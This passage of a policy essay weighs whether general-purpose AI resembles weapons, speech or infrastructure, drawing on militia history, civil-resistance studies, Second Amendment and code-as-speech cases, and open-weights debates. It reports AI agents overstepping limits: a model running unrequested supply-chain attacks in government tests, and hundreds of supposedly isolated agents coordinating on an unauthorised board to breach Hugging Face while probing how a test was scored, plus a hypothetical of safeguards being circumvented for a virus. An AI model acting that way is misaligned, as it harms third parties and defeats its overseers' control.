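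Like Boyle's firm, Open Source Defense has money at stake, since it invests in start-ups that it thinks increase decentralisation or individual freedom. Its main demand is that Anthropic and OpenAI sue the government rather than accept control over their models. Winning would leave the companies in charge of Fable and of OpenAI's hosted models, and their customers would be as dependent as before. A reader made a similar point in a comment under the post, writing that a government can easily pressure AI companies that lose a lot of money and need huge physical resources, while open-weight models that run locally are much harder to stop. The reader compared this with the earlier struggle over encryption, saying that the impossibility of stopping encryption had mattered more than any legal argument.

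Boaz Barak argues for spreading AI without appealing to arms. Barak, who works on AI safety and has ties to both OpenAI and Harvard, recalls in *All Watched Over* (2026) how hobbyists in 1970s California wanted small, cheap computers to free people from the mainframes of companies such as IBM. He fears that AI is moving the other way. A few parties might capture all its economic value, or people might hand more and more control to AI systems in return for economic or military advantage. He concludes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he includes a well-behaved AI among those parties. He admits that the risks are real, but warns that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms, such as the Soviet spies of the McCarthy period and the terrorists whom the US National Security Agency was pursuing when Edward Snowden worked there.

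Barak's model is the separation of powers in the US Constitution. His claim is easier to satisfy than the claim about arms, because several competing developers, together with courts and a legislature that had good AI of their own, could prevent a monopoly on intelligence even if no private citizen had downloaded any weights. It also doesn't depend on armed citizens being a good check on governments. But it gives less support to open release, since power can be divided in many ways that keep the weights of the most dangerous models private. Barak regrets that the United States is falling behind on open weights, but he leaves it to people, institutions and legislators to decide how to balance safety against individual autonomy.

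### Whether arms restrain governments

The argument needs evidence that arming citizens makes governments behave better, and Levinson offers a few examples. Writing soon after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, he quotes an argument that China's rulers would hardly have dared to do this if citizens had kept arms. He also points to Northern Ireland and the territories occupied by Israel, where the British and Israeli governments had failed to end resistance despite having much better weapons. These cases show that people with small arms can make it harder for a strong state to control them, but not that the state becomes less oppressive as a result. Britain, for example, responded to the violence in Northern Ireland by interning suspects without trial.

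The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth made a more systematic comparison in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They classed 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. Nearly all of the campaigns aimed to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

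Nonviolent campaigns also did better than violent ones when governments attacked them. Stephan and Chenoweth explain this mainly by participation. More people will join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a government loses sympathy when it shoots at people who are not shooting back. They also expected soldiers to be more likely to desert a government that ordered them to fire on unarmed crowds. Large-scale defections more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success, but nonviolence had no statistically significant effect on whether defections happened.

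More recent data are less encouraging for both methods. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, of which 51 per cent of the nonviolent and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. But since 2010, less than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded. Governments may have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on street demonstrations. Average participation at the peak of a campaign fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010.

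Critics have focused on campaigns missing from the data. If police break up a peaceful movement in its first week, historians may never hear of it, whereas a failed insurgency leaves bodies and newspaper reports. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this bias and asked experts to look for missing failures. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) describes a later search by the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq, who found 13 omitted campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin, 2020) added nineteenth-century cases and more from the twentieth, which lowered the nonviolent success rate to 48 per cent.

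Dworschak also reran the eight statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which try to separate the effect of nonviolence from other causes. In three of them, including the one with the most controls, nonviolence on its own had no statistically significant effect. In his simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was on average enough to overturn the main findings. He concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, not that civil resistance fails. The effect looks weak partly because the models hold the number of participants constant. If peaceful campaigns win because more people join them, comparing campaigns of equal size removes much of their advantage. The data on violent campaigns also has gaps, because its main source includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths and so misses uprisings that an army crushed at once.

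These criticisms cast doubt on the claim that peaceful resistance is twice as effective as violence, but they do not show that violence works better, and armed revolt still has a poor record. The data cannot measure deterrence, however. Madison hoped that an armed people would never need to fight, and if a government held back because it feared its citizens, there would be no campaign to count. The low success rate of armed revolts makes such fear less reasonable, but a government might still want to avoid a war it would probably win.

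If the participation explanation is even partly right, it affects which AI capabilities citizens need. People organising a general strike could use AI to translate messages, plan supplies and check official statements. They would gain nothing from its ability to help make a pathogen. A republican could therefore support wide access to capable AI and still want developers to remove the most dangerous knowledge from models before release.

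### Unequal computing power

A farmer with a musket was roughly a match for a soldier with one, and Madison's farmers outnumbered the soldiers. Citizens with downloaded models don't have that advantage. Barak notes that developers make AI more intelligent by using ever more computing power, data and electricity, so the systems are growing larger and moving into bigger data centres. Computing power also determines how many copies of a model can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. If 100,000 citizens each run one copy at home and a government runs ten million copies of the same model, the government's copies outnumber theirs by a hundred to one. The government can also download any open model that citizens can, and it may have better, unpublished ones.

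A government's extra copies of a model give it a serious advantage when it competes directly with citizens, for example when it searches for activists who are trying to hide or attacks their computers. But a tenant who wants to understand an eviction order needs a model that reads the law correctly, and she is no worse off because the housing ministry has a million copies. The same is true of a journalist looking for a contradiction in 5,000 pages of published accounts. Open models could do this work well even though they lag behind the most capable models. They would give citizens something like a free press's power to check the government, which is valuable but far short of the power to defeat an army.

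People who download a model no longer need its developer to run it, but those who rent the hardware depend on the rental company instead, much as Harrington's armed tenant would still have depended on a landlord. Citizens cannot afford to train their own models, so they also depend on companies to keep publishing new ones. If every developer stopped publishing, the existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind the government's models each year.

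### What a militia for AI would need

Citizens could reduce these disadvantages by pooling their resources, which would be closer to the historical militia than putting a model on every laptop. Williams suggests "militia-surrogates," institutions that do some of the militia's old work without handing out guns. His examples are universal national service and workplace democracy, which he hopes would teach people to act for the common good. He admits that this is circular, because a republic needs public-spirited citizens but citizens become public-spirited only by living in a republic.

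An AI version of Madison's militia might be a public computing centre that belongs to a city or a US state. It would have its own hardware and its own copies of the weights, so neither the national government nor a developer could switch it off by closing an account. Every adult would have a right to use it, including those who could not otherwise afford good AI. Members would elect the people who run it, as the militiamen had officers chosen from among themselves. They could use it to test the government's claims, inspect the AI that officials use to decide benefits or taxes, and protect local hospitals from cyberattacks.

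Just as militia laws required musters, inspections and registers, such a centre would also require training for users, keep records of what its models do, and limit dangerous requests. Open Source Defense would probably regard much of this as the regulation it opposes. The records would be dangerous if the national government seized them, so the centre would have to keep only those it needed to detect abuse.

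Local control would not guarantee good conduct. Southern state governments resisted the desegregation of schools, using local power against their own Black citizens. Kopel gives the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which cut off federal education money to segregated schools, more credit for ending their formal resistance than the few occasions when a president sent troops. That was a good result, but a president could use the same method to silence an AI centre that ran on federal grants. To be the independent check Madison had in mind, the centre would need its own source of money as well as its own machines.

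## Whether general-purpose AI counts as a weapon

Hobbes and Madison were arguing about weapons, so their conclusions apply to AI only to the extent that AI resembles a weapon. People judge whether something is a weapon by what its maker designed it for, what it can do, or how someone uses it. A sword in battle is a weapon by all three tests. The tests often give different results for general-purpose AI and for several of the things people compare it with.

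### Three tests and six cases

Under the design test, a thing is a weapon if its maker intended it to injure people, destroy property or threaten either. The capability test looks at how much harm a person could do with it. Anyone can kill with a brick, so this test is useful only as a measure of uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the thing than with other available means. Under the use test, a thing becomes a weapon when someone uses it as one or plans to.

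James Gately's *Caetano: A Dangerous Misreading of Unusual in Heller* (2016), a comment on a stun-gun case, describes a similar distinction in the common law between things that are "dangerous per se" and things that are "dangerous as used". A dagger is dangerous per se, whereas a kitchen knife becomes dangerous when a person picks it up to stab someone.

| | Designed as a weapon? | Able to do serious harm? | Used as a weapon? |
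|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Usually, though makers design some for sport | Yes | Seldom against people |
| Car | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Chemistry textbook | No | Only with materials and skill | Hardly ever |
| Encryption software | No, it protects information | Not by itself | Sometimes, for extortion |
| Hired bodyguard | Nobody designed him, but he may have trained to fight | Yes | When he uses force for his employer |
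| AI agent | Usually not | Depends on the model, its safeguards and its tools | Depends on the user, and sometimes on the agent |

Under the design test, a rifle is a weapon and a car is not, even though a driver who aims at a crowd can kill many people. Under the use test the two look alike, because most owners of either never attack anyone. *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Cavedon, Neily and Greenberg, 2026), a court filing by a libertarian think tank, cites a 2018 survey of people who had bought modern rifles. Of these buyers, 34 per cent bought them for personal protection, 36 per cent for target practice or informal shooting, and 29 per cent for hunting.

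A chemistry textbook explains reactions, but its reader still has to find the materials and carry out the work safely. Encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, cannot injure anyone, but a criminal can use it to coerce a hospital by encrypting its records and demanding money for the key. American officials once classified strong encryption as a munition for export purposes, and programmers challenged that rule in court.

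The bodyguard fits the tests badly. He can injure people and may do so on his employer's orders, but most people would call his gun the weapon. He can refuse an order, and a court can punish him if he obeys an unlawful one.

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, instead of only answering questions. Developers mostly build agents for office work and programming, so agents usually don't count as weapons under the design test. Their capability depends on what they can access, even when the model's weights stay the same. A model with access to a company's network can do harm that the same model couldn't do if it could only edit a spreadsheet.

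A law against assault can rely on the use test because it punishes people for what they have done. Licensing happens before any use, so it needs the design or capability test. A legislature that relied on design alone would exempt a general-purpose model no matter how much damage it could do. If it relied on capability alone, it would have to treat cars as weapons too, unless it set a threshold and weighed the benefits of anything above it.

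### What American courts count as "arms"

In American law, classing something as a weapon can protect its owner as well as restrict them, because the Second Amendment gives people a right to keep and bear "arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), excerpted by Teaching American History, the Supreme Court struck down Washington's ban on handguns in the home. It used an eighteenth-century dictionary's definition of arms as "weapons of offence, or armour of defence", and read "bear" as carrying them in case of a confrontation.

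*Heller* protects only weapons "in common use". The Supreme Court tied this limit to a historical tradition of prohibiting people from carrying "dangerous and unusual weapons". The idea of common use came from the militia. As Cavedon and colleagues recount, the court noted in 1939 that militiamen were expected to bring their own arms, of the kind in common use. But *Heller* made self-defence the centre of the right. The majority accepted that a militia as effective as those of the eighteenth century might now need highly unusual weapons, and that small arms might be useless against bombers and tanks. It said this could not change its reading. *Heller* therefore gives little support to people who want AI to serve as a check on government, because the models most useful against a modern state are likely to be the least common.

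The Supreme Court applied *Heller* to newer technology in *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016). Police had found a stun gun in the purse of Jaime Caetano, a homeless woman who carried it as protection against an abusive former partner. Massachusetts' highest court upheld her conviction, partly because stun guns did not exist when the amendment was adopted. According to Gately, the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the amendment covers arms invented later, a weapon is not "unusual" merely because it is modern, and a weapon need not be useful in war to be protected. The justices set the judgment aside, as SCOTUSblog's *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016) records, but did not decide whether states could ban stun guns. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a state may ban a weapon only if it is both dangerous and unusual.

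The "and" in *Heller*'s phrase "dangerous and unusual" matters a good deal for AI. Under Alito's version, a weapon must be both, so a government could not ban a dangerous weapon once enough people owned it. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans* points out that *Heller* misquoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote "dangerous or unusual".

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court told judges to compare modern gun laws with historical ones. A government defending a gun law must identify a well-established historical analogue, but not a "historical twin". The court acknowledged that any two things are alike in some respect. A green truck and a green hat are the same colour, for example, but people can wear only the hat. So judges should compare how heavily each law burdens armed self-defence, and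 why.

The justices are now considering how far these rules protect semi-automatic rifles. On 2 December 2026 they heard *Khaya v. Cook County*, along with a challenge to a ban in Connecticut. The case was called *Viramontes v. Cook County* until the court dismissed Cutberto Viramontes on 23 November, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Supreme Court to hear arguments over Cook County assault weapons ban*. The county then asked the court to drop the case as moot. It argued that the remaining individual plaintiff, Christopher Khaya, wanted a different rifle from those at issue, as CBS News' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear challenge to ban on AR-15-style rifles* reports. His lawyers said he also wanted an AR-15-style rifle, and the justices put off deciding that question.

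Reporters disagreed about how the court would rule. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* described a closely divided court, with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett probably deciding the outcome, while Mother Jones' *Supreme Court puzzles over how to overturn assault rifle bans* (2026) predicted that the court would strike down the bans. A ruling is due by early July 2027.

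The lawyers in *Khaya* in effect argued for different tests. The challengers relied on how AR-15s are used, since millions of people own them for lawful purposes. Elizabeth Prelogar, defending the bans, relied on design and capability. She said the rifles were designed to let one shooter kill as many people as quickly as possible, and that a weapon is "unusually dangerous" if its technical capabilities make it an outlier.

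Several justices were uneasy about protecting a weapon because it is popular. Justice Elena Kagan asked whether a state would be powerless to act regardless of the evidence about deaths, and the challengers' lawyer said yes, Mother Jones reports. Chief Justice John Roberts and Kagan also asked about a ban passed on the first day a gun went on sale, according to Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Finds Reasons Why Connecticut Can't Ban AR-15s*. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that legislatures could lose their power by waiting until a gun was popular. Legislatures might have only weeks to act on AI, because a popular open-weight model spreads quickly.

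Gorsuch suggested protecting any weapon that is a "linear descendant" of one that historically served both self-defence and the militia. A modern rifle might qualify as a descendant of the musket, but it is hard to see which eighteenth-century weapon an AI agent descends from. A customer of a hosted model also has nothing to keep or bear. Someone who downloads a model's weights has a file, but it needs a computer to run, and courts already disagree about whether parts of weapons are arms. SCOTUSblog reports that the highest local court in Washington, D.C., counted large ammunition magazines as protected arms, in conflict with five federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court of Washington State.

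A court would therefore probably not treat a general-purpose model as an arm. A program that only detects and blocks intruders is more likely to qualify, as a kind of "armour of defence". Even if it did, there would still be room to regulate it. *Heller* left conditions on commercial sales in place, and in *Khaya*, Barrett asked whether states could still "regulate the heck" out of AR-15s through licensing and taxes.

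### Cyber weapons and armed robots

Legal scholars were extending the Second Amendment to software and machines before capable AI agents existed. Kallberg (2019), in *The Second Amendment and Cyber Weapons*, asks whether the right to bear arms would protect private ownership of military-grade cyber weapons if the US government tried to ban them. He thinks their dual use weakens the government's case. For example, a program that finds holes in a network can help a thief break in or help the owner fix them.

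Dual use is a good reason to be careful about banning such a program, but a weaker reason to call it an arm. A hospital that scans its own network is doing maintenance, and it would need the program just as much without the Second Amendment. A victim who strikes back with a purely offensive cyber weapon may damage an innocent company, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over from other people. By contrast, someone who fires at a burglar can usually see who is in the room. Military-grade cyber tools are also rare in private hands, so the "dangerous and unusual" limit could exclude them from protection.

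Terzian (2013), in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, disputes that arms must be things a person can carry in their hands. He argues that *Heller* did not create that requirement and that the Constitution offers little basis for it. Robotic weapons were not yet arms, he wrote, but nothing in the law stopped them from becoming arms. If many people began keeping them for self-defence, the weapons would presumably be in common use.

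Terzian alternatively proposes that the Second Amendment protects a right to employ a bodyguard, "whether human or robot", which would not require a robot to be an arm. He draws an analogy to *Ezell*, a dispute over Chicago's ban on firing ranges, in which a federal appeals court recognised that a right to own guns implies a right to practise with them.

The obvious objection to Terzian's first theory is that *Heller* defined bearing arms as carrying them "upon the person or in the clothing or in a pocket". Differences between human and robot guards weaken his second theory. A human guard can see that his employer started the fight and withdraw, and if he doesn't, a court can jail him. A robot's owner would be solely responsible for its actions, even though he might not have known what it was about to do. A right to hire a guard also would not determine what equipment the guard may have,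 since the state can license him and forbid him to carry a machine gun.

In *"Gunba Control"*, Szymanski (2021) tests the idea on three imaginary semi-autonomous machines: a drone that guards the outside of a house, an armed robot dog for self-defence in public, and an armed robot that stays indoors. He concludes that the indoor robot could conceivably receive protection. That fits *Heller*'s emphasis on defending the home, but it helps little with software, which can run on a home computer and cause damage in another country.

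### Smith's case for regulating AI as a weapon

Noah Smith argues from capability in his March 2026 Noahpinion post. He writes that chatbots could teach or persuade people to do harm but could not do it themselves. AI agents can carry out long tasks, so they may soon let one person do violence that used to take a group of experts. He expects agents to become more powerful than any gun or tank, and asks why governments, which already keep tanks from private citizens, should treat agents differently.

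Smith's main example is an angry teenager called Eric, who gets round an agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus and find a laboratory to make it. A sample arrives in the post. Smith also imagines agents crashing cars, turning industrial robots against people, and sending military units false warnings of an attack.

He answers an objection based on cars, which can kill crowds but which governments let the public have because restricting them as tightly as guns would devastate the economy. Keeping ordinary people from using agents would also sacrifice large productivity gains. But he suspects the real reason nobody regulates agents as weapons is that nobody has yet used one for a massacre, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

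The car example weakens Smith's argument more than he admits. Governments test drivers, register vehicles, require insurance and set safety standards for manufacturers without classifying cars as weapons. His argument shows that a very capable machine may need strict rules, but these could be like the rules for vehicles or medicines rather than those for weapons. His tank example is also doubtful. He says that an American cannot own a tank with a working main gun, but federal law lets civilians register such a gun as a "destructive device", unless their state forbids it. So regulation ranges from a form and a background check to a complete ban even for weapons, and Smith does not say where AI belongs in that range.

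Eric's plan also needs a laboratory that will make a dangerous virus for a stranger, so order screening could stop him even if his agent worked perfectly. The only randomised trial of AI help for novices in a laboratory used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show whether later agents would help them. Smith claims that the public has these tools with essentially no oversight beyond the companies' own guardrails. This is more accurate for downloaded models than for hosted ones, whose developers can close the accounts of customers like Eric. But a company's guardrails are voluntary unless the law requires them.

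### What AI agents have done to computer networks

Evidence published after Smith's essay supports him much better on cyberattacks than on viruses. OpenAI classifies its models by how dangerous their capabilities are, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

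The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a supplier they trust. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) adds that nobody had asked for the attack and that its targets were outside the scope of the task. The tests were simulated, so the figures do not measure how often such an attack would succeed against a real company with staff on watch.

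Hugging Face suffered an intrusion between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were being tested on their cyber skills and were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in a *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

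By the capability test, agents that can break into a technology company are at least comparable to a burglar's tools or a military cyber unit. The use test has no clear answer, because no human chose Hugging Face as a target. The agents chose it while working on a task that OpenAI's staff had set them.

Older weapons offer only a partial parallel. One of the historical bans that Prelogar cited in *Khaya* covered trap guns, which fire at whoever disturbs them, without the owner there to aim. The law could hold the owner responsible because he set the trap and knew roughly whom it would hit. OpenAI was responsible for its agents in much the same way, but it could not have known where they would strike. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, but rules about who may own an agent would not have, since OpenAI did not want to attack anyone.

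### How AI differs from arms

The most important difference between a general-purpose model and a rifle is that the model has many more uses. A rifle is useful for little besides shooting, but a ban on general-purpose models would also deprive people of help with translation, tutoring and programming. Governments therefore have more reason to restrict particular capabilities than they do with rifles. Knowledge of pathogens is easier to restrict than the ability to find flaws in software, because tutoring and translation can be done without the first, but programming requires the second.

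Because AI models can be copied, a state can't enforce rules on them in quite the way it does on guns. If police seize a stolen rifle, the thief no longer has it, and replacing it takes steel and labour. Seizing a laptop with a model on it removes one copy of a file that may be on thousands of other machines. Gun registers also work because each gun has a serial number and can't be duplicated like a file.

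Unlike a rifle, which needs only ammunition, a large model needs a lot of hardware, so a state that cannot find every copy may still be able to find the machines needed to run hundreds of agents at once. This gets harder as developers make smaller models more capable.

AI developers can limit how their products are used in ways that gun manufacturers mostly cannot. A manufacturer cannot make a pistol that fires in self-defense but not in a robbery. A developer that hosts its model can allow a security test on a customer's own network and refuse to help attack someone else's, although it will sometimes block legitimate tests and sometimes assist attacks. As the developer gains power over criminals, it also gains power over lawful users. It can enforce these limits only while it alone holds the model's weights.

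Finally, apart from accidents, a gun fires only when somebody pulls the trigger. An agent chooses intermediate steps that its user did not specify, and at Hugging Face those steps included a crime. Gun law is mostly concerned with whether the owner is trustworthy. Regulators of agents would have to assess both the user's trustworthiness and how the agent behaves when its instructions leave room for choice.

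### AI as a supply of skilled labour

Several of these differences make an agent look more like an employee than a rifle, and a hundred rented agents look more like a staff. An agent takes instructions, uses tools, does many kinds of work and sometimes misunderstands its task.

The comparison explains the danger in Smith's story better than his comparison with guns. Without AI, Eric would have to recruit a virologist. Most would refuse, and some would call the police. Large crimes usually need skilled helpers, who may have scruples or fear prison, and detectives rely on this. An agent that obeys any instruction gives a criminal the skill without the risk of betrayal. A developer can restore some of that risk by training the model to refuse and by reporting suspicious customers, but only for models it controls.

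Treating agents as labour also suggests milder rules than treating them as weapons. Nobody needs a licence to employ a bookkeeper, but surgeons and, in Britain, private security guards must be licensed. The law could similarly leave most tasks open to any agent and restrict a few, such as probing other people's networks. Employers are also generally liable for harm their staff do in the course of the job, even if the employer did not order it. If that rule covered agents, OpenAI would be liable for the Hugging Face intrusion without anyone having to prove that it chose the target.

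AI agents differ from employees in ways that make them harder to govern. A court can influence employees directly because they want wages and fear punishment, but it can influence an agent only through the people who train, run or use it. Employees are also scarce and slow to train, whereas a company with enough computers can start a thousand copies of its best agent in a morning.

Because of that speed, the number of agents one person commands matters as much as the skill of each. American law has similarly distinguished armed groups from armed individuals. In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that barred private groups from drilling or parading with arms without a licence, even though their members could own rifles individually. A comparable rule for AI would let anyone run an agent but require permission to run a very large group. It would be easier to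 enforce than a ban on the weights, because running so many agents takes a great many computers.

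## Treating AI as a weapon, as speech or as infrastructure

A government can apply weapons law to something that is hardly a weapon, as the United States did when it put encryption software on its munitions list. People who oppose such controls usually reply that software is speech. Others compare AI to railways or electricity, which the owners have to supply to everyone on fair terms. These comparisons matter in practice because they determine who has to produce evidence and what happens if the evidence is unclear.

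### Who has to prove what

Suppose a company has trained a model about as capable as the best hosted ones and wants to publish the weights. The company's tests suggest the model might help people break into computer networks, but experts disagree about how much it would help.

If the law treats the model as a weapon, the company needs a licence and has to persuade an official that release is safe. Since the experts disagree, the official can refuse. Arms-export law works this way, but American law on owning guns is more permissive because the Second Amendment requires the government to justify its restrictions.

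If the law treats the weights as speech, the company can publish them without permission. A government that wants to stop it must persuade a judge, and American judges are especially reluctant to allow a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) states that the government must show in such cases that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A disputed forecast about cyberattacks would probably not meet that standard. Even a successful case may achieve little. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter on the subject.

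Infrastructure law focuses more on whether people can get a service they depend on. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses, which farmers could hardly avoid using. Railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers also came to have a legal duty to serve all customers at reasonable rates. An AI company with such a duty would have to accept customers without favouritism and give a good reason before cutting one off. It would not normally have to publish its weights, just as an electricity company must connect a house to the grid but need not hand over a power station. A regulator might order publication if hosted access still left customers too dependent on the company.

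| | Experts disagree about the danger | The company wants to publish | The company refuses to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | The state can say no | It needs a licence | The state is content, and may require it to guard the weights |
| Speech | The company can go ahead | It is free to, unless the state proves its case | It is free to refuse, because the state can rarely compel speech |
| Infrastructure | The regulator can require hosted access and leave the weights private | It may, within safety rules | It must still serve customers on fair terms |

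Supporters of open weights often use the speech and infrastructure arguments together, but the two conflict when a company wants to keep its model private. A right to speak generally includes a right to stay silent, so a developer could challenge a law requiring it to publish its model under the First Amendment.

The weapons approach has the advantage that officials can correct a mistaken refusal by allowing release later, whereas nobody can take back published weights. But officials are less likely to notice a mistaken refusal than a mistaken release. Victims will complain if a published model helps criminals, while people who would have used a safe model that officials blocked may never know what they missed.

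### Encryption and printed guns

In the early 1990s, exporting strong encryption required permission from the State Department. In 1994 the department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing the source code of encryption programs, but classed a disk with the same code as a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. He sued, and a district court ruled for him. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that source code is speech when cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It did not extend this to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model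 Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post his work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although "code is speech" became a slogan in Silicon Valley.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should also consider what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it.

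Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, has had less success. In 2013 the State Department used the arms-export rules to make the company take down its design for a plastic pistol. The two sides settled in 2018. The same year, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone except a licensed gun manufacturer, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and the Third Circuit ruled against it in February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the files let anyone with a 3D printer make a working pistol that has no serial number and that police cannot trace.

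The Third Circuit accepted that the First Amendment can protect code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns*, 2026). Defense Distributed had not shown that its files were expressive. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by the gun-control group Everytown Law, stresses that whoever claims the protection must show this. On this view, the government has to justify restricting code only after the programmer has shown that the code is expressive.

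Everytown Law treats the decision as a victory for regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the decision also improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if they can show it is expressive. In August 2026, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. The justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026), but this does not mean they will hear the case.

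### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that weights resemble object code. A person who knows a little Python can read the source code of a small model, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at billions of parameters. People mainly use weights to make a computer do something. He also rejects the argument that weights count as speech because they convey information about themselves. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who said that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, and that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. If conveying information in this way were enough, the First Amendment would protect almost any act.

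Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the resulting weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) similarly treats sharing weights as mainly conduct rather than speech. In Lawfare in 2024, Paradis argued instead that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they contain. He acknowledged that this was contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems.

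Restricting model weights could violate the First Amendment even though people can't read them. Nobody can read a digital music file either, yet a government could not ban a protest song by outlawing the file. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this point. He says that a ban on video games would violate the First Amendment even though their object code is not itself speech, and that limits on sharing weights might do the same if they stopped people from using a model. He replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights, but this works only while hosted models are available.

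The argument from use depends on whether a model's answers are speech, and if so, whose. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' editorial control over what their models produce. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so its answer is hardly a message from them. Peter Salib, a law professor, proposes treating AI outputs like loudspeakers, which help people speak. Governments need a good reason to restrict loudspeakers, but not as strong a reason as they need to silence a speaker. This approach also seems to fit model weights best, because publishing them gives other people a means of producing text rather than telling them anything in particular.

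The economist Bryan Caplan goes much further in *LLMs and SCOTUS*, published on Bet On It. He argues that if AI output is speech, almost all regulation of AI is illegal, although he expects the Supreme Court to side with the government anyway. A reader replied that most proposed rules, such as those on safety testing, regulate conduct rather than speech. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the reader's point. Agents carried it out by sending text to computers, but a human intruder who typed the same commands could not have defended them as speech.

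### The policy disputes of 2024 and 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known case for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024. He mostly treated AI as infrastructure, comparing Meta's Llama models to Linux, the free operating system on which much of the internet runs. He complained that Apple's control of its phones had limited what Meta could build, and argued that other businesses would not want to depend on a model that its supplier could change or withdraw. He acknowledged that open release suited Meta, which did not make its money by selling access to models. But he did not propose any duty to supply them. Meta could stop publishing its models at any time, and its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

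A week later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for now. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It considered marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. This in effect put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted restrictions. The agency did not decide whether weights are speech, although some groups had raised the constitutional issue with it. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), for example, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing and using open models.

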